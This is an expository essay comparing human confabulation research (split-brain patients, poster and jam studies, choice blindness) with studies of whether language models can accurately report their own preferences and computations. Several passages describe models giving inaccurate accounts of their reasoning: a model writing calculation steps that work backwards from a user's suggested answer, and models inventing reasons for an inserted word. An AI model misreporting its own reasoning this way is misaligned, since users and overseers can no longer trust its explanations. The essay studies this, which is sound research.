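In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They assigned each of 100 characters one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each kind of choice involved five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, by training them further on 50 of each character's choices. The training examples included the options and the choice, but not the weights.

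The researchers next gave the models 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind the models' decisions. The estimated weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the researchers presented similar options and asked the models to state their weight for each attribute instead of choosing. Across all 500 attributes, the stated weights correlated with the weights estimated from the models' own choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

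Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so knowing what buyers usually want did not help in guessing them. Plunkett and colleagues confirmed this by asking the original models, which had not had the extra training, for Macbeth's weights. The original models' answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The human observers inferred the weights from a record of choices, but the trained models could not do this because the conversation in which they reported the weights contained no choices.

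In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models to report their own weights, using the correct weights for 50 of the characters, and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models can't have memorised the answers for the test characters, because those answers never appeared in training. They may have become better at finding the relevant information, or they may have learned that the question was about Macbeth's peculiar tastes and not a sensible buyer's.

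The same training improved reports about 100 new characters for whom the models had no special preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. That is useful if people want to know why an ordinary model recommends one flat over another. But the weights here were not random, so when a model chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean, its choice and its report can both come from general knowledge about people and cereals. A different model with similar knowledge might report the weights equally well. To test this, the researchers would need the equivalent of Morris's observers.

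Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models' 0.74 is close to the best figure for people, about 0.80. The comparison is loose because the human figure averages correlations within individuals, while the models' figure pools 500 attributes across 100 characters. The people also had no training in self-report.

### A stored fact about oneself

A man whose wife has often told him he is impatient can report his impatience accurately without observing it in himself, because he can repeat what he remembers about himself. If he became patient, he might keep calling himself impatient until somebody corrected him.

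The models' reports may likewise be separate from the process that makes their choices. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might make a model choose condos with low ceilings and also make it tend to write a negative number when asked about Macbeth and ceilings. Both tendencies would come from the same examples, so the report would usually be accurate even though neither tendency affected the other. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit Plunkett and colleagues' study with strong controls against guessing, but note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than real-time monitoring.

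*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on self-reports can lead to "causal bypass", where a model's report is accurate but doesn't depend on the internal state it describes. More accurate self-reports after training therefore don't by themselves show that a model has better access to its internal states.

To test whether a model's reports come from a stored fact, researchers could change how the model chooses without retraining it, for example by altering the part of the computation that handles ceilings. If the choices shifted and the reports stayed the same, the reports would be coming from something other than the process that produces the choices. The altered part might do several jobs, so the researchers would also have to check that they hadn't damaged the model's ability to report.

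The objection applies to people as well. A participant who knew before the experiment that she hates small homes may have needed only that stored fact to give her report. But the fact might also have guided her choices, if she thought "I hate small homes" each time she rejected one. Her report and her choices would then have a common source, and it seems wrong to say that she didn't know why she chose as she did. It therefore matters whether the source of a report also produced the choices, and researchers can look for a common source directly inside a model.

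### A model that learned to choose before it could report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. They trained each model on the choices of 100 characters by adding an adapter, a small set of numbers that changes the model's computation while its original numbers stay fixed. They never trained the models to report weights.

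Models of every size learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the weights implied by their choices and the characters' random weights. Only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of also learning to report the new weights. Two smaller models' reports correlated negatively with their choices, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

They then adjusted the training of the largest model and tested it at different stages. After 1,000 steps its choices matched the characters' weights at 0.82, but its reports matched its own choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had been choosing competently for some time before it could accurately report how it was choosing, which it was never trained to do.

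Learning to choose a certain way doesn't guarantee an accurate report, so the late improvement needs an explanation. The model processes text through 64 layers, each working on the output of the one before. When Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter in successive layers, the later version of the model lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the first version did. They hypothesise that the model can put a preference into words only if the information is available early enough for its existing verbal report mechanism to use.

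They tested this on a 40-layer model that had failed to report its weights after ordinary training. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but did not improve when they trained only later layers. This supports the hypothesis, but it doesn't explain why the preferences in the largest model moved to earlier layers.

### Whether choosing and reporting use the same parts

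Atkinson and colleagues next asked whether someone could tell an accurate reporter from an inaccurate one without checking its reports. They trained 32 pairs of small new adapters, with one adapter in each pair built on the early version of the large model and the other on the late version. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data and chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported accurately.

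The researchers estimated how much each component of an adapter contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its reports. They compared the two lists of scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same pattern and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose an adapter had three components, with scores of 3, 1 and 0 for choosing. If the scores for reporting were 3, 0 and 1, the similarity would be 0.9, because the first component has the largest score in both lists. If they were 0, 1 and 3, the similarity would be 0.1.

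The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate ones, the components that mattered most for reporting and for choosing were both concentrated around layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, the components for reporting were still concentrated around layer 38, but those for choosing were concentrated around layer 49.

These scores are estimates, so the researchers also ranked an adapter's components by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many components as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

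This makes it less likely that an accurate report rests on a stored fact unrelated to choosing, but it doesn't show that the model observes itself choosing. The adapter might store something like "this character dislikes noise", which the model uses both to pick a washing machine and to answer a question about noise. As with the woman who hates small homes, the report would have the right source even though the model hadn't monitored anything.

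However, the average of 0.34 is well below 1, and the groups overlapped. Some accurate reporters had low scores, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", whose reports are accurate but have the wrong source, like the woman who looked for a respectable reason and happened to name the real one. A user therefore can't use the measure to decide whether to believe a particular model.

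All the accurate reporters were built on the version with more training, and the extra training might have raised the similarity in some way unrelated to reporting. To hold training constant, Atkinson and colleagues looked within the early version, which reported some of its 100 characters better than others. Similarity was higher for the characters it reported well, but the correlation was only 0.20, and the lower end of its uncertainty range was just above zero.

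Some details of the pattern may be peculiar to Qwen3. In another family of models, Gemma-4, accurate reports again appeared only in the larger of the two sizes tested, and models that reported accurately again held their preferences in earlier layers. But Gemma-4 showed no delay, since its reporting either improved along with its choosing or stayed poor. Even Qwen3's early failure largely disappeared when the researchers let the model write out its thinking before it answered. They don't explain why. Perhaps the model tried out some choices in the text and inferred the weights from them, as an observer would.

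All of these models were also role-playing. The researchers asked how Macbeth or Gregor Samsa would weigh the options, so an accurate answer may reflect knowledge of a character more than self-knowledge. The characters' preferences simply added together five attributes, with no interactions, whereas a real tenant might care about noise only if the bedroom faces the street. Because the preferences were so simple, the researchers could calculate the right answers and sort the models into accurate and inaccurate reporters. If a report couldn't be checked against choices, they would have to assume that high similarity still goes with accuracy.

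## Evidence from split-brain patients and from inside language models

Researchers who compare stated weights with choices have to infer what caused the choices from a pattern across dozens of them. With split-brain patients and language models, researchers sometimes know part of the mechanism behind a single choice, because a surgeon has cut the connection between the patient's hemispheres or because the model consists of numbers that a programmer can read and change. They can then check an explanation of that choice against what happened.

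### The shovel and the chicken coop

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy that nothing else relieves by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives what a person sees on the opposite side of the point they are looking at, and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere also mainly controls speech. After the operation, an experimenter can briefly show a picture to one hemisphere and keep most of its content from the other.

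In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient a snow scene on his left and a chicken claw on his right, then asked him to choose related pictures from a set. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which goes with snow, and his right hand pointed to a chicken. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that when the experimenter asked why, he replied, "Oh, that's simple," and said that the claw went with the chicken. According to *Creative brains*, he added that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop.

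The patient correctly explained why he chose the chicken. His explanation for the shovel is a standard example of confabulation, because the snow scene had apparently guided his left hand and the hemisphere that produced his speech had no information about the scene. "I don't know" would have been accurate. Still, his justification for pairing the shovel with the chicken was sensible, since a shovel is useful for cleaning a coop.

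Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that builds an explanation from whatever information it has. *Creative brains* describes it as unable to tolerate uncertainty. But the patient's case can't show how often other people form explanations this way. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* points out that in healthy people information passes from the right hemisphere to the left, where it receives a verbal label. If the patient's corpus callosum had been intact, he might have mentioned the snow.

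### How divided the patients are

Research on split brains has produced thousands of publications about a small group of people. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers who disagree about how to interpret the results, warns that the patients also differ from one another. Surgeons cut only the corpus callosum in some patients, but cut further connections in others. Left-handed patients may have more language in the right hemisphere. A result from one patient may therefore not hold for another.

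In the classic description, a split-brain patient says he saw nothing on the left, while his left hand picks out the object that was there. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, compare this with findings in people with amnesia or damage to the visual cortex, who could also respond correctly to things they denied having seen. But in later tests, split-brain patients could report that something had appeared, and where, anywhere in their field of view, using either hand or even speech. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a patient who said he saw "nothing" may have meant that he couldn't identify the object.

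Which hand a patient answers with also matters less than the classic description implies. One patient matched pictures better when they appeared on his left, whether he answered with his left hand, his right hand or in words. Perception seems to be more divided than the control of responses. Most patients can't say whether a shape on the left is the same as one on the right, although they can judge whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended.

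De Haan and colleagues discuss three explanations for the remaining unity, and all three could be partly right. Information may cross through deeper connections that the surgeon left intact. Each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. Or the hemispheres may have learned to exchange cues, for instance through tiny movements of the eyes or face.

If the left hemisphere can partly control the left hand, it might have picked the shovel because of the coop, which would make the patient's explanation true. The snow scene is still the more likely cause, since patients' left hands have found the right object in many experiments where the left hemisphere had no information about which object to choose. That conclusion depends more on those experiments than on one man's remark.

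The reviewers agree that nobody yet knows whether such a patient has one conscious mind or two. *Visual integration across fixation*, a study of a single patient, found that automatic processing was divided but deliberate processing seemed unified. If the man with the shovel had two minds, the one that spoke was explaining the other's choice, as an onlooker would, and if he had one, he was wrong about why he made his own choice. Either way, his explanation about the coop was a plausible guess that had nothing to do with the snow.

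### Whether a model's earlier computation is out of reach

If Sarkar (2024) is right in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, a language model always explains its answers without access to what produced them, as the patient's speaking hemisphere does. Sarkar argues that the later run that produces the explanation can't access the training data, the parameters or the activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its output) that produced the first answer, so it is "theoretically impossible" for the explanation to reflect them. On this view, asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't help.

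Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain. Sarkar thinks that even the term "post-hoc rationalisation" implies too much reflection. The texts can still help users think critically about an answer. Sarkar suggests that a chatbot should say it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against what it wrote.

The claim about access seems too strong, because the activations from which the model computed its answer can feed into its explanation. If the software has discarded those activations, it can recompute them from the same text. Atkinson and colleagues' results on early and late layers suggest that this access is limited, but it is still more than the patient's speaking hemisphere had to the snow scene.

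Sarkar also sets a high standard by requiring explanations to mention parameters or activations. Sarkar acknowledges that people don't mention their neurons. If we want to know whether a stated reason was a cause, it is enough for the explanation to name what made the difference, provided the explanation would have changed if something else had made the difference. A model could in principle meet this lower standard, but many explanations don't.

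### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produces a rough total near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method taught in schools. The researchers did not find these steps in the computation that produced the answer.

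Their evidence is limited because the method, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, traces the steps in a "replacement model", where parts that are easier to interpret stand in for parts of the original. The researchers therefore also altered the original model. They gave it a text in which it had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume, which it apparently did by adding 36 to a year ending in 9. When they replaced the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" step with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as we would expect if the step supplies the last digit.

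The model's explanation is partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, but it did not carry a 1 or compute the exact sum of the tens.

But "How did you get that?" can also be a request to show that the answer is correct. A teacher who asks a pupil this usually wants to see a valid method, such as carrying the 1. If the model was answering that question, its explanation is a sound justification and needn't describe its computation. The past tense counts against this reading, since the model wrote that it had "carried the 1". But it learned to explain sums from text in which people use those words, and it learned to add by a different process, so its training didn't have to make its explanation match its computation.

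A researcher could distinguish the two readings by telling the model that she already knows the school method and is asking only how it computed the answer itself. If it still wrote that it had carried the 1, it would be giving a false account of itself. If it wrote that it couldn't tell, the first explanation was probably an answer to the teacher's question. She would have to try several wordings, because a model could also have learned from its training text to say that it can't tell.

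The pupil and the model may differ because the pupil has an intermediate step to recall. A pupil who carries a 1 briefly holds it in mind and can report it afterwards, as Ericsson and Simon would predict. The model answered in one word, with no written steps to consult. If it had first written out the addition of the ones and then the tens, it might have got 95 by carrying.

A model can also write steps to fit an answer it has been given. In another of the Anthropic researchers' examples, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said he had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated this, but the trace shows that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written steps changed to match. When the problem used the square root of 0.64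 instead, which the model could calculate, it reached 0.8 whatever the user suggested. The model wrote its steps before its final answer in both problems, and only the trace and the changed suggestions showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer in the cosine problem.

### Adding a concept to a model's activations

In the addition example, researchers compared a model's report with its computation but did not alter the computation. They can learn more by changing the computation and seeing whether the report changes too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used concept injection to do this with several of Anthropic's Claude models.

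To inject the concept of bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average activations for similar requests about other words. The resulting list of numbers roughly represents bread, and he could add it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", and asked it to say whether it detected one and what the thought was about. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes the full prompt for a similar test, in which the model is told that half the trials are injections and half are controls.

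Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model answered coherently and said it had detected a thought before it named the right concept. The order matters because injecting the concept of bread tends to make a model write about bread, and a model that had already written "bread" could infer from its own text that something was odd. Requiring the model to report the thought first rules out that explanation.

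Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly described the injected thought in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. A "yes" from the model would therefore be informative, but a "no" would mean little, because it missed or wrongly described around 80 per cent of injections. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

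The injections might have made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because that let it write about the injected concept. In another version, Lindsey told the model to discuss a concept of its own choice if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

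The result depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Successful reports also included details that nobody could check, such as a claim that a thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey warns that such descriptions may be confabulated even when the detection is real.

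### A word put in the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests the claim that a model can't look back at what it computed. He gave a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Before it could answer, he inserted a word, such as "bread", as though the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

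In other trials, he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations at the earlier sentence. The written conversation was the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 was now more likely to say that it had meant to write "bread". Injecting a different concept didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting the concept of bread later, when the model was reading the question of whether it had meant the word.

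If the model had decided whether the word was its own only by rereading the conversation, the injection at the earlier sentence should have made no difference. The model seems to have compared the word with what it had computed before the word appeared. Wu's models could catch a false statement about their choice by checking the written record, but here the record itself was false, so the model could detect this only from its activations. This is good evidence against Sarkar's claim that a later run has no access to the activations behind an earlier one.

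When the model accepted the word, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, although Lindsey had both inserted the word and injected the concept. In one case, it began such an explanation and then withdrew it as too strange. So a model's claim to have meant a word can depend on its earlier activations, while the same answer gives a made-up account of what caused them.

Lindsey doesn't think the model has a general ability to observe itself. Injections worked best slightly past the middle of the model in this test, but about two thirds of the way through in the detection test. He infers that the model uses separate mechanisms, each of which may be quite narrow.

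### Telling an injection from an odd prompt

Singh and colleagues argue that experiments like these don't yet show introspection in the strong sense, in which a system inspects its own states. For that, they require privileged access, meaning that the report can't be worked out from the input alone. They also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

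The second condition is harder to meet. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its internal states to do so, but nobody would say it is observing them. Singh and colleagues also imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a certain size. This program could reliably detect injections without representing them as anything.

Some earlier experiments fail even the first condition. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues gave a model sentences about people's actions, some of them unethical, with labels calculated from the model's own activations. The model then labelled new sentences with accuracy well above chance. But it could have done this from the text alone, because the unethical actions shared a label. Singh and colleagues removed that clue by calculating the labels from an arbitrary pattern in the activations, which a model with access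 to its own activations could still have used. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

In another experiment, a model had to predict how strongly it would hold to a fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by saying that Rome, not Paris, is the capital of France. A simple program that received only the words "France" and "Rome", with no access to the model's later layers, predicted this more accurately than the model did (57 per cent against 48 for Gemma-3-27B). Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders had matched the women who read the job application.

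Concept injection meets the first condition, because nothing in the input reveals the injection. Singh and colleagues object that the activations in Lindsey's trials were unusual whenever he had altered them and normal otherwise, so a model that detected something unusual would score just as well as one that detected an injection.

They therefore added what they call a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and put a strange passage at the start of the prompt. It told the model that it was obsessed with, say, sushi, and that everything it wrote must relate to sushi. They couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models in this way, because outsiders can't alter those models' activations, so they used five models that anyone can download. Four of the five often classed the odd prompts as injections. This table gives the percentage of trials in which three of the models reported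 an injection, when their only other option was to report that nothing had happened:

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Odd prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

Gemma reported injections far more often after odd prompts than after real injections. The Qwen model in the table was the exception among the five and almost never reported an injection. Two others, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, detected real injections and gave few false alarms on normal trials, as Claude had, but they also labelled odd prompts as injections.

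A model with only two options might call an odd prompt an injection for lack of a better answer, so Singh and colleagues ran the test again with "prompt manipulation" as a third option. The models still couldn't reliably distinguish injections from odd prompts. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B identified 40 per cent of the injections and classed 38 per cent of them as odd prompts. It reported injections less often after odd prompts (17 per cent), so its answers were somewhat informative, but the difference may only mean that the injections disrupted it more.

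Injections worked best at different depths in Lindsey's study and this one, which makes the comparison less clear. Lindsey's worked best about two thirds of the way through the model, while Singh and colleagues got the most accurate detection in Llama-3.1-70B by injecting concepts at layer 2 of 80. At that point the model has done little more than take in the words, so an injected concept may affect the later layers much as an extra word in the prompt would. A model could then confuse the two even if it had access to its later layers.

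Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald make a different criticism, based on experiments in which models detected that something was wrong but often couldn't identify the injected concept and guessed common words instead. Training can greatly improve detection. A model that another team trained specifically for the task detected 95.5 per cent of injections with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues set such results aside because the training may create a special-purpose detector.

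Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that models can introspect. A person can notice that she is anxious without knowing whether the coffee or the interview caused it, and a model might likewise represent its own state correctly but be wrong about the cause. Telling injections from odd prompts wouldn't be enough to meet the second condition, since a model might have a separate detector for each. Singh and colleagues also want evidence from inside the model, and mention *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* as a first step.

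The second condition may be more than we need to decide whether stated reasons are causes. If the light in flat A caused a model to recommend it, and the model's explanation names light for that reason, the explanation is faithful even if the model never represents itself as making a recommendation. The first condition matters more, for the same reason that Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with those of outsiders.

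### What would count against a claim about the inside

When a model's explanation leaves out a planted hint, the computation that produced the explanation may or may not have used the hint. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that reading more explanations can't show which happened, and proposes a standard for evidence from inside the model.

The hint in this study was a statement that a domain expert had concluded that a particular option was correct, and that option was always wrong. The hint raised the rate at which three small models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to explain their answers. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8 per cent of explanations attributed the answer to the expert.

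Researchers usually look for three signs that a model has used a piece of information: a few components strongly affect the result, copying activations from one computation into another changes the output, and a pattern in the activations reveals what the information was. Eftekharizadeh points out that each sign can appear even when the model did not use the information. For example, a component may matter for producing any fluent text, and copying in almost any activations from another computation may disturb the output.

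Each sign therefore needs a control that is as similar as possible but is unrelated to the particular hint. If a researcher copies in activations from a run where the expert named option B, she should also copy in activations from a run where the expert named C. If both shift the explanation by the same amount in the same direction, the shift does not depend on which option the expert named.

The most impressive result comes from one model, in which Eftekharizadeh found a pattern in the activations that predicted almost perfectly which option the expert had named. Altering the activations along that pattern shifted the model's output during its explanation much more than altering them along a random one. Eftekharizadeh then shuffled the labels, so that they no longer matched the options the expert had named, and searched for a pattern in the same way. Altering the activations along this meaningless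 pattern produced 61 to 76 per cent of the original effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on the pattern predicting which option the expert had named.

None of the three signs passed its control in the three main models. A fourth model passed one test, but the real and control alterations differed in size. Changing the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so the model may have been responding to the agreement. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and both problems rather than changing the test to remove the pass.

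A failed control shows only that the experiment did not establish a connection. The hint could still have reached the explanation through components that nobody altered, or in a form that the search for patterns would miss. Gazzaniga and LeDoux could be fairly confident that their patient's speaking hemisphere lacked the snow scene, because a surgeon had cut the main route between the hemispheres. These models have no equivalent cut, so the hint could have influenced an explanation that doesn't mention the expert.

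## How giving reasons changes the preference

Researchers who test an explanation usually treat the choice as settled and the explanation as something added afterwards. This is a safe assumption about the choice itself. If a woman chooses a flat on Monday and first thinks of a reason on Tuesday, when a friend asks her why, that reason can't have caused her choice. But the question may change her preference from then on, and if she hasn't yet signed the lease, it could even change which flat she takes.

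### Strawberry jam and posters

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In the version Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel present in a teaching video, the correlation with the experts was nearly 0.6 without the analysis and under 0.2 with it. In a second study, 243 students chose university courses. Those who analysed their reasons made choices further from expert opinion. So did those who had to evaluate every attribute of every course, apparently because doing so made the courses seem more alike.

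People need not share an expert's taste in jam, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, tested whether people who analyse their reasons end up less happy with what they choose. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, two of which showed cats. About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject and university. The experimenter threw away the reasons about the posters without reading them. After the women had rated the posters, she left each of them alone to choose a poster to take home.

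In the comparison group, 20 of 21 women took an art poster, but only 14 of the 22 who had given reasons did. If those 22 had chosen like the others, about one would have taken a humorous poster. Eight did, so giving reasons probably changed about seven choices. Chance would not usually produce a difference this large, but seven choices are only limited evidence for a theory.

About three and a half weeks later, a researcher reached 40 of the women by telephone and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a scale combining these answers, where 0 was the overall average, the comparison group scored 0.26 and the women who had given reasons scored −0.26. Just before choosing, the two groups had rated the posters they took equally highly, so the women who gave reasons hadn't settled for something they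 disliked.

Wilson and colleagues think it is hard to say what is good about a Monet but easy to say what is good about a humorous cat poster. The women wrote about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, while their reasons about the art posters were more evenly balanced. The women then adopted the attitude their reasons implied. For the average woman, the attitude implied by her reasons about each poster correlated at 0.93 with the liking she reported a few minutes later. Once a woman had her poster on the wall, she presumably stopped thinking about her reasons and went back to seeing it as she normally would.

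If regret comes from choosing the wrong poster, women who gave reasons but still took an art poster should have been as satisfied as women in the comparison group who took one. Instead they scored lower, at −0.10 against 0.23. These groups are small, and who ended up in them depended on which poster each woman chose, so the gap may mean little. But giving reasons may also have spoiled some women's enjoyment of a poster they would have chosen anyway.

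According to Wilson and colleagues, giving reasons changes a preference only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with it. A woman who likes a painting and says it is for the colours will go on liking it, even if the colours had nothing to do with it. A change is less likely with something like a can opener, since there are few plausible reasons for liking one and they are probably the real ones. It may also be less likely for people who know the subject. Women who had taken few art courses rated the art posters much lower after giving reasons (5.6 against 7.4 out of 9), and those who had taken more did not, though with so few women the evidence for that difference is weak. Disrupting an attitude can be a good thing, as with racial prejudice.

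Choosing a flat is more like choosing a poster than choosing a can opener. If the friend had asked for the woman's reasons before she signed, she might have found it easier to talk about flat B's second bathroom than about how flat A feels in the morning. She could have taken flat B for that reason and started to miss flat A's light by the end of the month.

### Defending a choice one never made

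By secretly swapping people's choices, experimenters can see what happens when people give reasons for an option they rejected. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), the Lund psychologists repeated their card trick with faces, then asked participants to choose from the same pairs again. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In the second round, they were more likely to choose a face they had first rejected if the experimenter had passed it off as their choice. They also rated such faces as more attractive when they saw them one at a time at the end.

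This result avoids a problem with an older method. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate several things, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item usually goes up and that of the rejected one goes down. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, which Leon Festinger described in 1957. People find it uncomfortable to remember the good points of something they rejected, so they play those points down.

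But random noise in the ratings can produce the same pattern on its own. Suppose the woman's true liking is 7 out of 10 for flat A and 5 for flat B, but on Monday she happens to rate both at 6. She will probably choose flat A, because she does like it more. When she rates them again on Friday, the most likely scores are 7 and 5. Flat A seems to have gained a point and flat B to have lost one, though her liking for them hasn't changed.

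When the faces are swapped, the same noise works against the effect. A person who turned down a face probably liked it less, so they should turn it down again. Selection could still explain part of the result, because people may miss swaps mostly when they had little preference between the faces, and they would often change their choice in those cases anyway.

People might come to like whatever they believe they chose, even if they give no reasons for it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) reports two experiments that tested whether giving reasons makes a difference. In the first, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly reversed some of the answers. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected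 about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues later in the session and again a week later, both groups had moved towards the false answers, but the group that had argued for them had moved considerably further. The second experiment, with 232 people, had the same result. This is the most direct evidence that made-up reasons can change what people think, although arguing takes longer than confirming, so the extra time spent on the false answers may have contributed.

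Preference change presumably has limits. Johansson, Hall and Chater joke in *Preference Change Through Choice* (2011) that nobody's preference for cake over death could be shifted, however little Festinger paid them to say otherwise.

### A dissonance experiment in 39 laboratories

In one classic method, people write an argument against their own view. According to dissonance theory, those who do this freely can't blame the experimenter, so they relieve the discomfort of contradicting themselves by moving towards the view they argued for. Those who had no choice have an excuse and should move less.

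In 2024, David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues published a test of the prediction that writing an essay against their own view changes people's attitudes more when they are free to refuse. The study had 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some wrote such an essay after the experimenter stressed that they could refuse, others were told to write one, and a third group wrote about something neutral. Freedom to refuse made no significant difference to people's attitudes afterwards, so the central prediction failed. But people who had been free to refuse ended up closer to their essay's position than people who had written the neutral essay.

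That leftover effect is easier to explain if arguments persuade the person who produces them, as they apparently did with the posters and the political opinions. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The failure concerns one procedure, and dissonance may still operate elsewhere, but that procedure is no longer good evidence that discomfort drives the change. The poster study also fits dissonance theory poorly, because the women grew less fond of what they had chosen, though Wilson and colleagues suggest they might have been even less happy without dissonance.

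### Asking a model for its reasons first

Asking a language model for its reasons first can change its answer, since the reasons are then part of its input. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to answer as American residents of various political parties, both renters and homeowners, and say whether they would support affordable housing two miles away or an eighth of a mile away. Each model answered with the choice alone, with the choice followed by a brief rationale, and with the rationale first. The table gives the percentage of 360 answers that differed from the model's choice-only answer.

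| Model | Choice, then rationale | Rationale, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6 | 20.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6 | 29.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4 | 35.3 |

The middle column matters because some answers would change by chance, even without a rationale. For Gemma, almost all of the change seems to come from putting the rationale first. For Phi-4, about two thirds as many answers changed when the rationale came afterwards as when it came first, so only the remaining nine points or so seem to be due to the order.

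Gemma also became less supportive of the housing, by about a third of a point on a four-point scale. Writing a rationale may have drawn its attention to how near the housing would be, much as the cats distracted the women from the Monet, but topic counts don't explain the models' shifts in support. All three models mentioned distance more often when the rationale came first, yet Gemma's mentions rose the least and its support fell the most, while Phi-4's mentions rose the most and its average support hardly changed. Cai and colleagues didn't test whether what the rationales said caused the shifts.

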